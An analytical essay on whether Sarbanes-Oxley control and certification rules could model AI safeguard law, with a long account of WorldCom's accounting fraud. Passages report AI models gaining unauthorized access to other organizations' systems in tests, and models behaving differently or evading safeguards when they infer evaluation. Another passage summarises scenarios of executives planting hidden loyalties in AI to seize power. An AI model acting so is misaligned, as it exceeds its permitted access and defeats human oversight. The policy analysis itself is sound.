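# Sarbanes-Oxley internal control mandates as a template for legally required AI safeguards

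## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the proposal to copy it for AI

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a United States federal law on how public companies (roughly, companies whose shares or bonds the public can trade) prepare their accounts and have them audited. The Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign statements about the accounts and the company's internal checks on them. At many companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those checks. President George W. Bush signed the Act on July 30, 2002, after accounting scandals at two large companies, Enron and WorldCom.

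More recently, lawyers, accountants and others have suggested a similar law for AI developers, with safety controls in place of accounting controls. The suggestion is attractive because the Act deals with a problem that AI developers share, which is that the people who run a company are best placed to get around its controls.

### What failed at Enron and WorldCom

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in late 2001 after using separate legal entities, known as special purpose vehicles, to make its finances look healthier than they were. Its auditor had approved the accounts. WorldCom, a telecommunications company where senior finance executives had ordered false entries in the books, went bankrupt in the summer of 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* (2002), the Sarbanes-Oxley bill began as a response to Enron and seemed to lose momentum until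 the news about WorldCom revived it in late June. On June 28 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, ordered top executives of companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to certify their reports personally, as Lyke notes in *Auditing and Its Regulators* (2003). The Senate passed its version of the bill on July 15, and the president signed the final text about two weeks later.

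The report that accompanied the Senate bill, the Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), shows most clearly what Congress wanted to fix. After ten hearings, the committee attributed repeated failures of audits and of corporate responsibility to weaknesses in the system rather than to a few dishonest people. The accounting profession largely supervised itself, through what one witness called "a bewildering array of monitoring groups". Audit firms also sold consulting services to the companies they audited, which gave them a reason to keep management happy. The committee therefore proposed an independent board to oversee auditors, limits on the other services they could sell to audit clients, and more direct responsibility for senior managers.

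### The terms of internal control

Internal control is a process that a company runs to give reasonable assurance that it will meet a stated objective. The standard account comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint initiative of several groups with an interest in the subject. COSO published its framework in 1992 and updated it in 2013. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control over Financial Reporting*, the framework covers objectives of three kinds (operations, reporting and compliance) and divides internal control into five components:

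- the control environment, meaning the company's standards, structures and values, including the example that its leaders set;
- risk assessment, in which managers work out what could stop the company from meeting its objectives;
- control activities, the specific checks, such as approvals and reconciliations;
- information and communication, so that people know what their duties are and can report problems;
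- monitoring, to find out whether the other components work.

This definition covers more than money. A company could in principle use the COSO framework for the objective "no one uses our AI systems without authority", which is one reason accountants draw the analogy so easily.

The Act covers a narrower category, internal control over financial reporting, which means the controls that give reasonable assurance that a company's published accounts are reliable. The SEC's definition includes keeping accurate records, making payments only with proper authorization, and preventing or promptly detecting unauthorized use of the company's assets that could materially affect the accounts. It also describes the process as designed by, or under the supervision of, the company's principal executive and financial officers, who are among the people the controls must restrain.

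Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty. US securities law defines it as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. The Center for Audit Quality says controls can't promise more because people make mistakes, companies weigh the cost of controls, and fraud, collusion or management override can defeat a control however well it is designed. Management override means senior managers bypassing controls that work against everyone else, or ordering others to bypass them. This standard is sensible for financial accounts, since investors can live with an occasional misstatement, but it is less clearly adequate where a single failure could be irreversible.

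A material weakness is a deficiency in these controls, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement. "Material" means large or important enough to matter to investors. For example, if one clerk can both add a new supplier to the payment system and approve payments to it, and nobody reviews the result, the company may have a material weakness if the sums are large enough. This is true even if the clerk has never stolen anything, because the test concerns what could happen. Section 302 of the Act requires executives to report material weaknesses to their auditors, but the Act's list of definitions does not include the term.

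The clerk's company lacks segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry out and conceal an improper act. The Center for Audit Quality gives the example of a supply room, where one employee has access to the room and another keeps the inventory records. The logic is that two people are less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone. Accountants also classify controls by reach and timing. An entity-level control, such as oversight by the board's audit committee, covers the whole company, while a process-level control covers one activity, as when staff match delivery receipts to invoices before paying a supplier. Preventive controls stop an improper act before it happens, and detective controls reveal it afterwards.

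### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required companies to have internal accounting controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added duties to assess those controls, vouch for them and let outsiders examine them. The table lists the main duties.

| Section | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under SEC oversight | Register the firms that audit public companies, set auditing standards, inspect the firms and discipline them |
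| 301 | The audit committee, made up of independent directors | Hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor; set up a channel for complaints, including anonymous ones from employees |
| 302 | The chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify each annual and quarterly report, take responsibility for the controls, evaluate them, and tell the auditors and audit committee of material weaknesses and of any fraud by management |
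| 303 | Officers, directors and anyone acting under their direction | Refrain from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor |
| 404(a) | Management | Assess, in each annual report, whether the controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of the year |
| 404(b) | The outside auditor | Attest to and report on management's assessment |
| 802 | Anyone; auditors in particular | Refrain from destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation (up to 20 years in prison); auditors must keep their working papers for five years |
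| 806 | The company and its officers, employees and contractors | Refrain from punishing an employee who reports suspected fraud to a federal agency, to Congress or to a supervisor |
| 906 | The chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify in writing that periodic reports comply with the law and fairly present the company's finances; for a willfully false certificate, up to $5 million and 20 years in prison |

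Section 404(b) originally had no exception for small companies. Later exemptions have narrowed the requirement, and the Center for Audit Quality now describes the outside audit of controls as a duty of "most large public companies".

Congress prescribed hardly any specific controls in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. No section requires a company to have two signatures on large payments, for example. Managers choose the controls, and the Act holds them accountable for the choice. A law requiring AI developers to keep three named safeguards would be more prescriptive than Sarbanes-Oxley. It would need one part that defines what the safeguards must achieve, as the 1977 law does for accounting, and another on certification and audit.

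The other feature is that the Act tries to deter executives from overriding controls, without making override physically impossible. A chief financial officer can still tell a subordinate to enter a false number. But the subordinate has some legal protection if she reports it, the auditor no longer answers to the officer, shredding the evidence is a serious crime, and the officer must certify the resulting financial report. There is now a good deal of evidence on whether this deterrence worked.

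### The threat from senior insiders at AI developers

The case for controls that bind the leaders of AI companies rests on a threat that has little to do with accounting. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power illegitimately, including in an established democracy. They count the leaders of frontier AI projects among the likeliest culprits, along with heads of state and military officials. (A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models.)

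The argument starts from why coups are hard. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and a workforce to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that check. The head of an AI company could then exploit this in at least two ways. He could reserve the most capable systems for himself, perhaps on grounds of security, and use them for strategy, persuasion or hacking. Or he could have the company's AI workforce make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and if AI had already replaced most of the staff, no other human might know. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until governments and armies relied on systems with a hidden allegiance.

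All of this presupposes AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the paper was published. The paper also makes no claim about how many executives would want to do such a thing. Its most plausible scenario is that someone begins by seeking a moderate amount of power and then seeks more. The threat is therefore speculative in a way that accounting fraud was not in 2002, when Congress was responding to two companies that were bankrupt or nearly so. The reason for acting early is that the safeguards have to be in place before AI becomes that capable.

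Companies usually design their security against outsiders and junior staff. Davidson and colleagues argue that the greatest danger comes from insiders, above all senior executives who have special permissions or can demand them, and that security must therefore withstand "even the most senior insiders". Three of the safeguards they discuss are at issue here.

Multi-party authorization is a technical rule that blocks a sensitive action until two or more designated people have approved it. The action might be copying a model out of the company's secure servers, or changing the code that trains the next one. The rule implements segregation of duties in software. Davidson and colleagues use the term "separation of duties" when they recommend dividing model development among different teams.

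Logging is a detective control: the system automatically records who used the AI, when and for what, and someone other than the user reviews the record. Its value depends on keeping the record out of reach of the people it describes.

A refusal safeguard is training or filtering that makes an AI system decline prohibited requests, whoever makes them. Such a system would refuse to help an executive hide a secret loyalty in its successor. Accounting also has automated controls, but none replaces the conscience of a reluctant employee. A refusal safeguard would have to do roughly that in a company where AI does most of the work.

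The safeguards depend on one another. Developers often keep a model without refusal safeguards for research, and anyone with access to it has no refusals to get past. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest logging the use of such models, requiring multi-party approval for it, or not training them at all.

### Why a company policy is not enough

A developer could adopt all three safeguards as internal policy, but the same leadership could drop them just as quickly. A chief executive who finds the two-person rule inconvenient can change the rule, appoint two approvers who always approve, or have an engineer make an exception. Davidson and colleagues say that company policies are easier to establish than laws but also easier to remove. They concede "a real risk" that a powerful leader would remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power.

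Davidson and colleagues give plausible reasons to think voluntary safeguards have some value. Many people who would take power if it were easy would not work hard to get it, so a modest obstacle may stop them. In one of their examples, a leader considers a coup only after an unrestricted AI system points out that it would be the best way to achieve his goals. Without access to that system, he might never have had the idea. A safeguard that takes little of researchers' time is also hard to remove on a pretext, because its removal needs explaining. But these reasons apply to opportunists. Against a determined chief executive, an internal policy depends on colleagues who are willing to defend it. Davidson and colleagues want governments to require the safeguards through procurement, regulation and legislation.

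If the law required AI safeguards, an executive could still order employees to remove one, but the order would be illegal and they would have grounds to refuse. For the law to have this effect, someone outside the company must be able to find out that the safeguard is gone. In accounting, certification and attestation serve this purpose.

### Who proposes the Act as a model

The idea of copying Sarbanes-Oxley for AI was in circulation by March 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, reviewed public comments on AI accountability. Drawing on those comments, NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) described a requirement closely matching section 404, under which public companies involved in AI would assess their internal controls over AI risk management each year and auditors would attest to the assessment. It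 also described an oversight board for AI auditors, similar to the PCAOB. The agency presented these ideas as composites of commenters' suggestions and did not analyze the financial laws in detail. One of the warmest endorsements of the financial model came from PwC, one of the largest audit firms, which would presumably benefit from the additional work.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, made the most prominent recent proposal in *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, a November 2026 article in The Korea Times distributed by Project Syndicate. She was responding to the planned stock-market listing of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. She writes that Claude produces more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, while the company's own prospectus shows how hard such agents are to supervise. For instance,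 a model that infers it is being evaluated may behave differently or try to get around its safeguards.

Zhang's argument for drawing on securities law relies on four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Investigators traced the incidents to miscommunication between Anthropic and its testing partner and to badly configured test environments. Zhang concludes that AI safety is as much an organizational matter as a technical one. Securities regulators already work to prevent organizational failure, and she cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as an example of how they do it. She proposes similar rules for critical AI-safety controls, within the existing framework of securities audits and financial disclosure. The rules could include continuous oversight, regular assessments by independent auditors, and regulatory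 scrutiny of material weaknesses in management's safety controls.

She also makes a political argument. The Trump administration has rejected mandatory safety testing, and public pressure has been too weak to change that, partly because most people lose nothing directly when safety fails. Once AI developers are listed on the stock market, people's investments and pensions will depend on them, and shareholders will have reason to demand better controls. She adds that no regulatory framework is foolproof, and that shareholders can hold managers accountable when organizational failures happen.

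Zhang's proposal adopts the Act's assessment and audit of controls but does not mention personal certification, the part of the Act that bears most directly on executives. A preprint, *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), includes personal certification along with independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls. It differs from Zhang's proposal in focusing mainly on developers that overstate what their systems can do and chatbots whose humanlike manner leads users to trust them too much. It argues that AI companies now resemble public companies before 2002, since they report on themselves, know far more than outsiders do and have reasons to be less than truthful. The comparison is plausible, but it gives no reason to think the Act fixed these problems at public companies.

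Some people who make the comparison don't mean it as praise. Erik Prusch, chief executive of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, was a chief financial officer when the Act came into force. In ITPro's *ISACA CEO says AI compliance will be like 'SOX on steroids'*, he recalls that companies took years to learn what the Act required, even though they had a regulation to work from. He expects companies will have to do the same work for AI rules five or ten times faster, before anyone has settled what the controls should be. He was talking about businesses that use AI, but the difficulty is at least as great for those that develop it.

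These proposals all concern safety controls in general, not executives seizing power, and extending them to that threat raises at least three complications. Zhang's incidents were mistakes, and controls generally work better against mistakes than against deliberate evasion by top executives. Her political mechanism relies on shareholders losing money when safety fails, but a chief executive who used the company's systems to gain power over a government might make them richer. Finally, the Act's duties to certify reports and assess controls apply only to companies that must file periodic reports with the SEC, so a private developer with no such reports to file would be exempt. A legislature could address this last problem by writing a separate statute for frontier developers, but the other two are harder to solve through drafting.

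### The argument in five premises

The case for requiring the three safeguards through a law modelled on the Act can be put as follows:

1. Controls can bind executives, including those with the power to bypass them.
2. Personal certification deters executives from weakening the controls or lying about them.
3. Attestation by outside auditors makes a company's claims about its controls credible.
4. The Act's mandates reduced fraud at a bearable cost.
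5. AI safeguards can be certified and attested as accounting controls are.

A law should require frontier developers to maintain multi-party authorization, logging and refusal safeguards, their executives to certify these safeguards, and independent auditors to attest to them.

The argument depends most on premise 1. If a determined chief executive can always get around the controls, the other premises describe a system that only helps honest companies avoid mistakes. That would still have some value, because many failures are accidents, but it would not address the threat that Davidson and colleagues describe.

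Premises 2 and 3 can fail separately, and a legislature could adopt one mechanism without the other. Certification relies on the threat of prison, but an executive who hopes to end up in control of the state may not expect a court to be able to impose the sentence. Any deterrence would have to come early, while the executive is still making small exceptions and has a career to lose.

Premise 4 has the most data behind it, though the data are about accounting. Misstated accounts are common enough for researchers to compare them across companies and years. A seizure of power through AI may never happen, or may happen once, so no comparable study will be available in time to be useful. Even a strong finding that the Act reduced fraud would support the AI version only by analogy, and the strength of that analogy depends on premise 5.

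Two decades of experience with accounts cannot show whether premise 5 is true, because financial auditors work from accounting principles that a recognized body maintains, and AI has no settled equivalent for deciding whether a model's refusals are "effective". Timing is also a problem, because management's assessment under section 404 describes the controls as they stood on the last day of the financial year. That is often good enough for accounts, which cover a whole year and which the company can correct later. But an executive who switched off a log in March and restored it in November could still pass a year-end assessment in December.

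## Management override: when executives bypass their own controls

The first premise in the argument for copying the Act is that controls can bind even executives who have the power to bypass them. WorldCom had many of the controls that textbooks recommend, but for about three years they did not bind its executives.

### What counts as override

COSO defines management override as overruling prescribed policies or procedures "for illegitimate purposes", either for personal gain or to make the company's performance or compliance look better than it is. A manager might override a control to meet a sales forecast, protect a bonus or hide a breach of a loan agreement.

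Executives who override a control use their rank to bypass it. A chief financial officer can tell a clerk to make an improper entry without having to bribe her. A control failure, by contrast, needs no bad intent. A clerk may forget to match an invoice to a delivery receipt, or the company may never have designed a check. Collusion is an agreement between people with separate duties to defeat the separation, as when the employee who enters invoices and the employee who approves them split the proceeds. In practice override and collusion overlap, since subordinates who carry out an improper order and keep quiet about it are colluding with the person who gave it.

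Managers sometimes depart from a control for good reasons. After a flood, a finance chief might pay an emergency contractor without the usual second signature and report the payment to the audit committee. COSO calls this management intervention and considers it necessary because no one can write a procedure for every event. Managers who intervene generally do so openly and under a policy, or tell the appropriate people, while those who override a control usually leave no record and mean to hide what they did.

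COSO distinguishes management override from management intervention by purpose and by openness. For an AI safeguard, openness would be the easier test to apply, because it is much simpler to show that an executive left no record than to show what he intended. An executive who switched off a model's refusals for his own use could say that research required it, and he might even believe it.

### How WorldCom hid its costs

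In July 2002 WorldCom's board asked three directors who were new to the company to investigate its accounts. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, traced more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and early 2002. They could not interview the main suspects, so their account of who knew what relies on documents and other employees.

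Most of the fraud concerned line costs, the costs of carrying calls and data. They made up about half of WorldCom's expenses, and investors watched them closely as a share of revenue. WorldCom kept reporting a share of about 42 percent when the true figure was typically above 50 percent.

In 1999 and 2000, WorldCom executives misused accruals to lower the company's reported costs. An accrual is a sum that a company sets aside for bills it expects to receive. If the bills turn out lower than expected, the company may release the excess, which reduces its reported costs. WorldCom improperly released about $3.3 billion. Sometimes nobody had checked whether there was an excess. In other cases, managers saved a real excess for a bad quarter or used money set aside for a different kind of expense.

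By the end of 2000 the executives had no large accruals left, and they turned to capitalization. A company that buys a cable can record the price as an asset and spread the cost over the years it uses the cable. A fee for using someone else's cable this month is an operating expense, which the company must deduct from profit immediately. WorldCom's own accounting policy prohibited treating line costs as assets. When a manager suggested doing so in July 2000, the controller, David Myers, and the director of general accounting, Buford Yates, told him that accounting rules did not support it.

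Nine months later, WorldCom did it anyway. On April 17, 2001, operating managers reported that they could not cut line costs to the target, and the projected share for the quarter was about 50 percent. On April 26, the company announced 42 percent. Beresford and colleagues conclude that Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, apparently made the decision, with at least the cooperation of Myers and Yates.

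A director in the General Accounting group gave a manager one page of amounts and account numbers, and on April 20 the manager took $771 million out of line costs. The entry did not concern her because she often booked entries of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support. Part of the amount went first into a temporary account, where the director said they were "parking" it. After a few days of further transfers, $544 million was in Construction in Progress, an account for unfinished building projects, and an unjustified accrual release covered the remaining $227 million. Similar entries followed in each of the next four quarters.

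| Quarter | Line costs recorded as assets | Where they first went | How staff reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2001 | $544 million | Construction in Progress | The manager who made the entry saw nothing unusual |
| Q2 2001 | $560 million | Construction in Progress | Employees voiced concerns to each other, and one started looking for another job |
| Q3 2001 | $743 million | Transmission and communications equipment | Two accounting groups had come to expect the entry |
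| Q4 2001 | $841 million | Furniture and fixtures | Some employees refused to take part |
| Q1 2002 | $818 million | Fixed assets, which a manager allocated later | More employees refused, including a director in General Accounting |

The five transfers totaled about $3.5 billion. Without them, WorldCom would have reported a pre-tax loss in three of the five quarters. In the first quarter of 2002, for instance, it reported a profit of $240 million instead of a loss of $578 million.

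Beresford and colleagues found clear evidence that Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, knew of some of the devices that inflated revenue. They had no direct evidence that he knew about the capitalized line costs, although Sullivan told a director that Ebbers had known the amount to within $100 million. (A jury convicted Ebbers of securities fraud in 2005.)

### Why the ordinary controls did not stop an order from the top

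On paper, WorldCom's segregation of duties was reasonable. Capital spending required an Authorization for Expenditure form. One group made entries in the general ledger. Another kept the inventory of assets and a third tracked capital spending, and these two regularly compared their figures.

Sullivan's entries had no such form, because staff made them directly in the ledger as adjustments from headquarters. The other two groups then found hundreds of millions of dollars of new assets that nobody had authorized, so the separation did let employees who had no part in the original entry notice it. By the second quarter of 2001, the head of the group that tracked spending had worked out that someone was choosing the amounts to produce a particular level of line costs. But neither he nor the others who had noticed could block an entry.

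When an employee refused to take part, the task passed to someone else, because the system did not require any particular person's consent. In early 2002 Brian Higgins, a manager in the spending group, told his boss that he would not take part, so his boss did the work himself. In April the director in General Accounting who had passed on the first instructions refused to ask his staff for another entry. Yates then asked the head of the asset group, who also refused and said nobody in his group would do it. Two weeks later Betty Vinson, in General Accounting, made the entry. A rule at an AI developer that any two employees must approve an action would have the same defect if the chief executive could keep asking until two agreed.

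Beresford and colleagues give several reasons why so many people complied, most of them ordinary. Employees feared for their jobs, particularly in Mississippi, where WorldCom was one of the largest and best-paying local employers. One man worried that he would lose his immigration status. Some accountants thought their job was only to enter numbers. Others trusted Sullivan, to whom *CFO Magazine* had given an excellence award in 1998, and assumed he had found a loophole. Senior managers also belittled people who asked questions. In late 2000 Sullivan gave $20,000 of his own money to each of seven managers, including Myers and Yates. They said he had asked for nothing in return.

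Employees who did object had no effective way to raise their concerns. Under company policy, they were supposed to contact their manager, Human Resources or the legal department. The investigators learned of only two complaints to Human Resources about accounting. WorldCom acted on neither, and both employees left soon afterwards. Internal Audit, the department that checks a company's controls, reported in most respects to Sullivan.

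Executives could also turn controls against the people who were meant to use them. Restricting access to the ledger is normal security practice, but in July 2001 Myers used it to keep Internal Audit away from the headquarters adjustments. In September 2001 the budget staff, under instruction, retroactively cut the year's line cost budget by $2.7 billion, so the normal check of costs against the budget no longer showed anything strange. When Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, planned to look at Construction in Progress, the head of the asset group moved the first quarter's $544 million into ten supposed fiber-optic assets of exactly $54.4 million each.

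### How internal auditors found the entries

Internal Audit nearly found the fraud in late 2001, while reviewing capital spending. It received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion over three quarters, about a third of the company's total, to "Corporate". An audit manager asked what kinds of projects this covered, but the final report listed $174 million and explained the missing sum in a footnote. The auditors were reviewing operations rather than the accounts, and one of them said the department wanted to avoid digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

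Ebbers resigned in April 2002, and by May KPMG had replaced Andersen. Cynthia Cooper, who ran Internal Audit, started a second review of capital spending early and extended it to the accounting. On May 29 a manager explained a gap between two reports as "prepaid capacity", which he said was running at about $800 million a quarter. Myers suggested in emails that there was little to audit. Sullivan asked Cooper to wait until the third quarter because senior managers had things to "clean up" first, but she continued the review.

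Gene Morse, one of Cooper's auditors, quickly found an entry once he had access to the computerized journal, because it was so large and so round. That spring, an operations director who had full access to the accounting system for an unrelated project also spotted the entries in minutes. On June 17, Cooper and a colleague asked Vinson to explain the entries. She referred them to Yates, who referred them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not invent any. The audit committee met on June 20 and again on June 24, when KPMG and Andersen both rejected Sullivan's accounting. WorldCom fired him and announced the misstatement on June 25.

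Cooper's case is some evidence that internal auditors can expose a fraud by their own superior. But she succeeded only after the chief executive had left, when she had a new outside auditor and a sympathetic director to turn to, so it's hard to say how far she would have got a year earlier. Perhaps the most transferable lesson is about access. Anyone who could see the ledger could easily recognize the evidence, and the executives had worked hard to limit who could see it.

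### What auditors must now do about override

The board that Congress created to oversee auditors has since written rules aimed at this kind of fraud. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, adopted in 2007, governs the audit of internal control over financial reporting. It requires the auditor to evaluate whether a company has controls that address the risk of override, and suggests where to look:

- significant transactions that are outside normal business or unusual in timing, size or nature, especially if they lead to late or unusual entries;
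- entries and adjustments at the end of a reporting period;
- dealings with related parties, such as a company that an executive owns;
- significant estimates by management;
- the incentives and pressures that might lead managers to falsify results.

Under the same standard, auditors must test the entity-level controls that matter to their conclusion. These include controls over management override, the work of internal audit and the audit committee, and the process for closing the books. Auditors must also evaluate the control environment by assessing whether management's style promotes good control, whether managers, particularly top managers, have sound ethical values, and whether the board or audit committee understands and carries out its oversight role. Ebbers reportedly called an effort to write a code of conduct a "colossal waste of time", and an auditor would now have to weigh that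 remark.

According to the PCAOB's auditing standard, some entity-level controls, such as the ethical tone at the top, affect the chance of catching a misstatement only indirectly. Others are precise enough to catch one by themselves, and an auditor who finds such a control may skip further tests for that risk. At smaller companies, where senior managers do more of the accounting, the PCAOB suggests that the audit committee may need to supervise more closely to compensate.

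A second standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, covers how auditors consider fraud when they audit a company's accounts, and it gives the company's own controls only limited weight. Its premise is that management has a "unique ability" to commit fraud because it can manipulate the records and may override controls that appear to work. Auditors must therefore perform three sets of procedures specifically to address the risk of override.

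Auditors must select journal entries and check the support for them. If they have tested the company's controls over entries and found them effective, they may be able to check fewer, but they must still check some. The warning signs include round numbers, unusual accounts, entries made after the close of a period with little explanation, and entries by people who don't normally make them. WorldCom's entry of exactly $560,000,000 on July 17, 2001, would have shown at least two of these signs. Auditors must also compare last year's major estimates with what happened, to see whether management's judgment is biased in one direction. This comparison might have revealed WorldCom's misuse of accruals. They must also ask what business purpose each significant unusual transaction served and whether the right people authorized it.

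Auditors must report any fraud by senior managers directly to the audit committee. However, the PCAOB accepts that a properly conducted audit may miss a fraud. Auditors are not trained to authenticate documents, and several employees may give them the same false explanation.

AI has nothing similar yet, but the journal-entry test would be fairly easy to adapt. An inspector could sample changes to a model's training code and check who approved each one, rather than rely on the developer's assurance that its approval system works. Identifying suspicious changes would be harder, because inspectors don't yet have the experience that taught auditors that false entries tend to have round amounts and be recorded late in the reporting period.

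### Sections 301 and 303 as rules against override

Section 301 puts the audit committee, rather than executives, in charge of the outside auditor and of resolving disagreements between the auditor and management. To count as independent, a director may not accept consulting or other fees from the company beyond pay for board service, or be affiliated with it in other ways.

Section 301 also requires a channel for complaints to the audit committee. Members of WorldCom's asset group told the investigators that they had nowhere to complain, because their superiors were requesting the entries and Internal Audit answered to Sullivan. A direct line to the audit committee would have bypassed both their superiors and Internal Audit. It might have worked, since the committee acted within days of receiving Cooper's findings in June 2002.

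But WorldCom already had an audit committee. It met for as little as three to five hours a year, and its members did not understand how Andersen conducted its audits. Beresford and colleagues remark that the board appeared, at least in form, to satisfy many of the checklists of the time. A law can require directors to be independent much more easily than it can make them curious about what the company is doing.

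Section 303 bans fraudulent pressure on the auditor, and WorldCom's managers provided many examples of the conduct it targets. They gave Andersen altered revenue reports, with questionable items moved to less obvious places, and repeatedly refused it access to the computerized ledger. When an employee asked about a large discrepancy, Yates reportedly threatened to throw the employee out of the window if the auditors saw the numbers.

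The ban extends to people acting under an executive's direction, which matters because executives rarely alter documents themselves. A subordinate who alters them is also breaking the law, which gives her a reason to refuse that she can state openly. Still, the section helps only if auditors react to obstruction. Andersen knew it was not getting full cooperation but did not tell the audit committee.

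### How often top executives are involved

WorldCom was unusually large, but the involvement of its top executives was typical of the frauds that regulators pursue. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study commissioned by COSO, examined all 347 public companies it could identify that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud in enforcement releases from 1998 to 2007. It excluded restatements that resulted from honest errors.

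The SEC named the chief executive in 72 percent of the cases and the chief financial officer in 65 percent. It named at least one of them in 89 percent, up from 83 percent in a similar study covering 1987 to 1997. Within two years after the SEC's investigation ended, prosecutors had indicted about 20 percent of the chief executives and chief financial officers, and courts had convicted just over 10 percent.

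The 89 percent figure shows that serious accounting fraud usually involves the top of the company, so a control system that binds only junior staff misses most of the problem. Its main limitation is that the sample contains only frauds that happened and came to light, which leaves out any company where a control deterred a finance chief from trying. The figure therefore doesn't show how often controls fail against executives who are tempted. It also counts allegations of "some level of involvement", which may fall short of ordering the fraud, and the SEC may prefer cases against senior people.

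Beasley and colleagues also compared the companies with similar ones that had no known fraud. They found relatively few differences in board characteristics, and some were the opposite of what was expected. This casts some doubt on section 301's reliance on the composition of a board committee, although the study provides little information about how the committees behaved. Few of the frauds took place after the Act, and Beasley and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion about whether it worked.

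### Whether entity-level controls raise the cost of override

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national association, called override "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention" in the subtitle of *Management override of internal controls* (2005), its pamphlet on the role of audit committees. Sceptics reason that executives can promote or dismiss the employees who operate the controls, so the controls are only as strong as the executives want them to be. Adding more controls of the same kind does not solve this, they argue, because executives have the same power over the employees who operate those.

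The best reply is that entity-level controls are different in kind because they involve people the executive cannot so easily instruct. An audit committee can protect an internal auditor, and an outside auditor can examine the ledger. Executives can still override controls, but they have more people to deceive, and deception leaves evidence. WorldCom's executives had to alter reports, rewrite a budget and disguise assets, and investigators later used that evidence to reconstruct what they had done. The accounting researchers Donelson, Ege and McInnis found that companies with weak entity-level controls were more likely to have a fraud come to light later, which is consistent with this reply.

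I find the reply convincing for accounting, but it depends on the fraud having to continue, as accounting fraud usually does and AI misconduct may not. Myers told the auditors that the entries were difficult to stop once they had started, and in the cases Beasley and colleagues studied, the average fraud lasted 31 months. Controls get another chance to catch such a fraud every quarter. An executive who wanted to copy a model off the company's servers, or plant a hidden loyalty in its successor, might need to override a control only once. Controls that catch an offender only after repeated attempts would be of little use against that, so AI safeguards would have to rely more on prevention than the Act does.

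### A founder who controls the board

Suppose the founder of a frontier developer is also its chief executive and holds a majority of the votes. He chooses the directors, and they choose the audit committee. The independence rules keep him off the committee, but he can fill it with people who take no fees from the company and owe their seats to him. If they object to something he does, he can replace them.

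Ebbers never had this power. He dominated WorldCom's board because its members deferred to him, and when they stopped, he had to leave. Internal Audit exposed the fraud within about two months of his departure. If he had held most of the votes, the directors could not have relied on keeping him out. The PCAOB's fraud standard lists domination of management by one person, without compensating controls, as a risk factor for auditors. But that example applies to a business that its owner does not manage, so it is unclear whether it would cover this founder.

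An executive may not need to override a safeguard, because he can have the board abolish it, record the vote in the minutes and tell the staff. Judged by openness, this looks like a legitimate change of policy.

An executive can achieve only so much by overriding accounting controls, because he does not write the accounting rules. If his board voted unanimously to record line costs as assets, the accounts would still be false, and an outside auditor could still say so. The auditor might also have to notify the SEC, for instance about an illegal act with a material effect on the accounts. An AI founder faces the same limit only if someone outside the company decides what the safeguards must be. If the law merely required developers to follow their own safety policies, he could comply by changing the policy first.

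## Personal certification by executives

If the law specifies what a safeguard must do, an executive can avoid the safeguard only by secretly weakening it or lying about it. Premise 2 in the argument for copying the Act is that a personal signature deters both. The idea slightly predates the Act. *New Crimes and Punishments* (Dervan, 2011) describes a ten-point plan that President Bush had by March 2002, under which chief executives would personally vouch for their companies' disclosures and would not profit from erroneous accounts. Bush wanted regulators to carry out the plan, but Congress wrote both requirements into the statute.

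### What the officers sign

Section 302, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that:

- they have reviewed the report;
- to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- they are responsible for internal controls, and have designed them so that material information reaches the officers themselves;
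- they have evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report, and the report contains their conclusions;
- they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant deficiencies, material weaknesses, and any fraud, "whether or not material", that involves management or others with a significant role in the controls;
- they have indicated whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

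The words "based on the officer's knowledge" qualify only the statements about the report's accuracy. The statements about controls mostly describe what the officers themselves have done, so they can hardly claim not to know whether those are true. Officers must also disclose any fraud by management, however small. At WorldCom, this duty would have required Scott Sullivan to disclose his own fraud.

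Section 906, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, adds a shorter certification with criminal penalties. The same two officers must state that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these standards faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer "willfully certifies" it with the same knowledge, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

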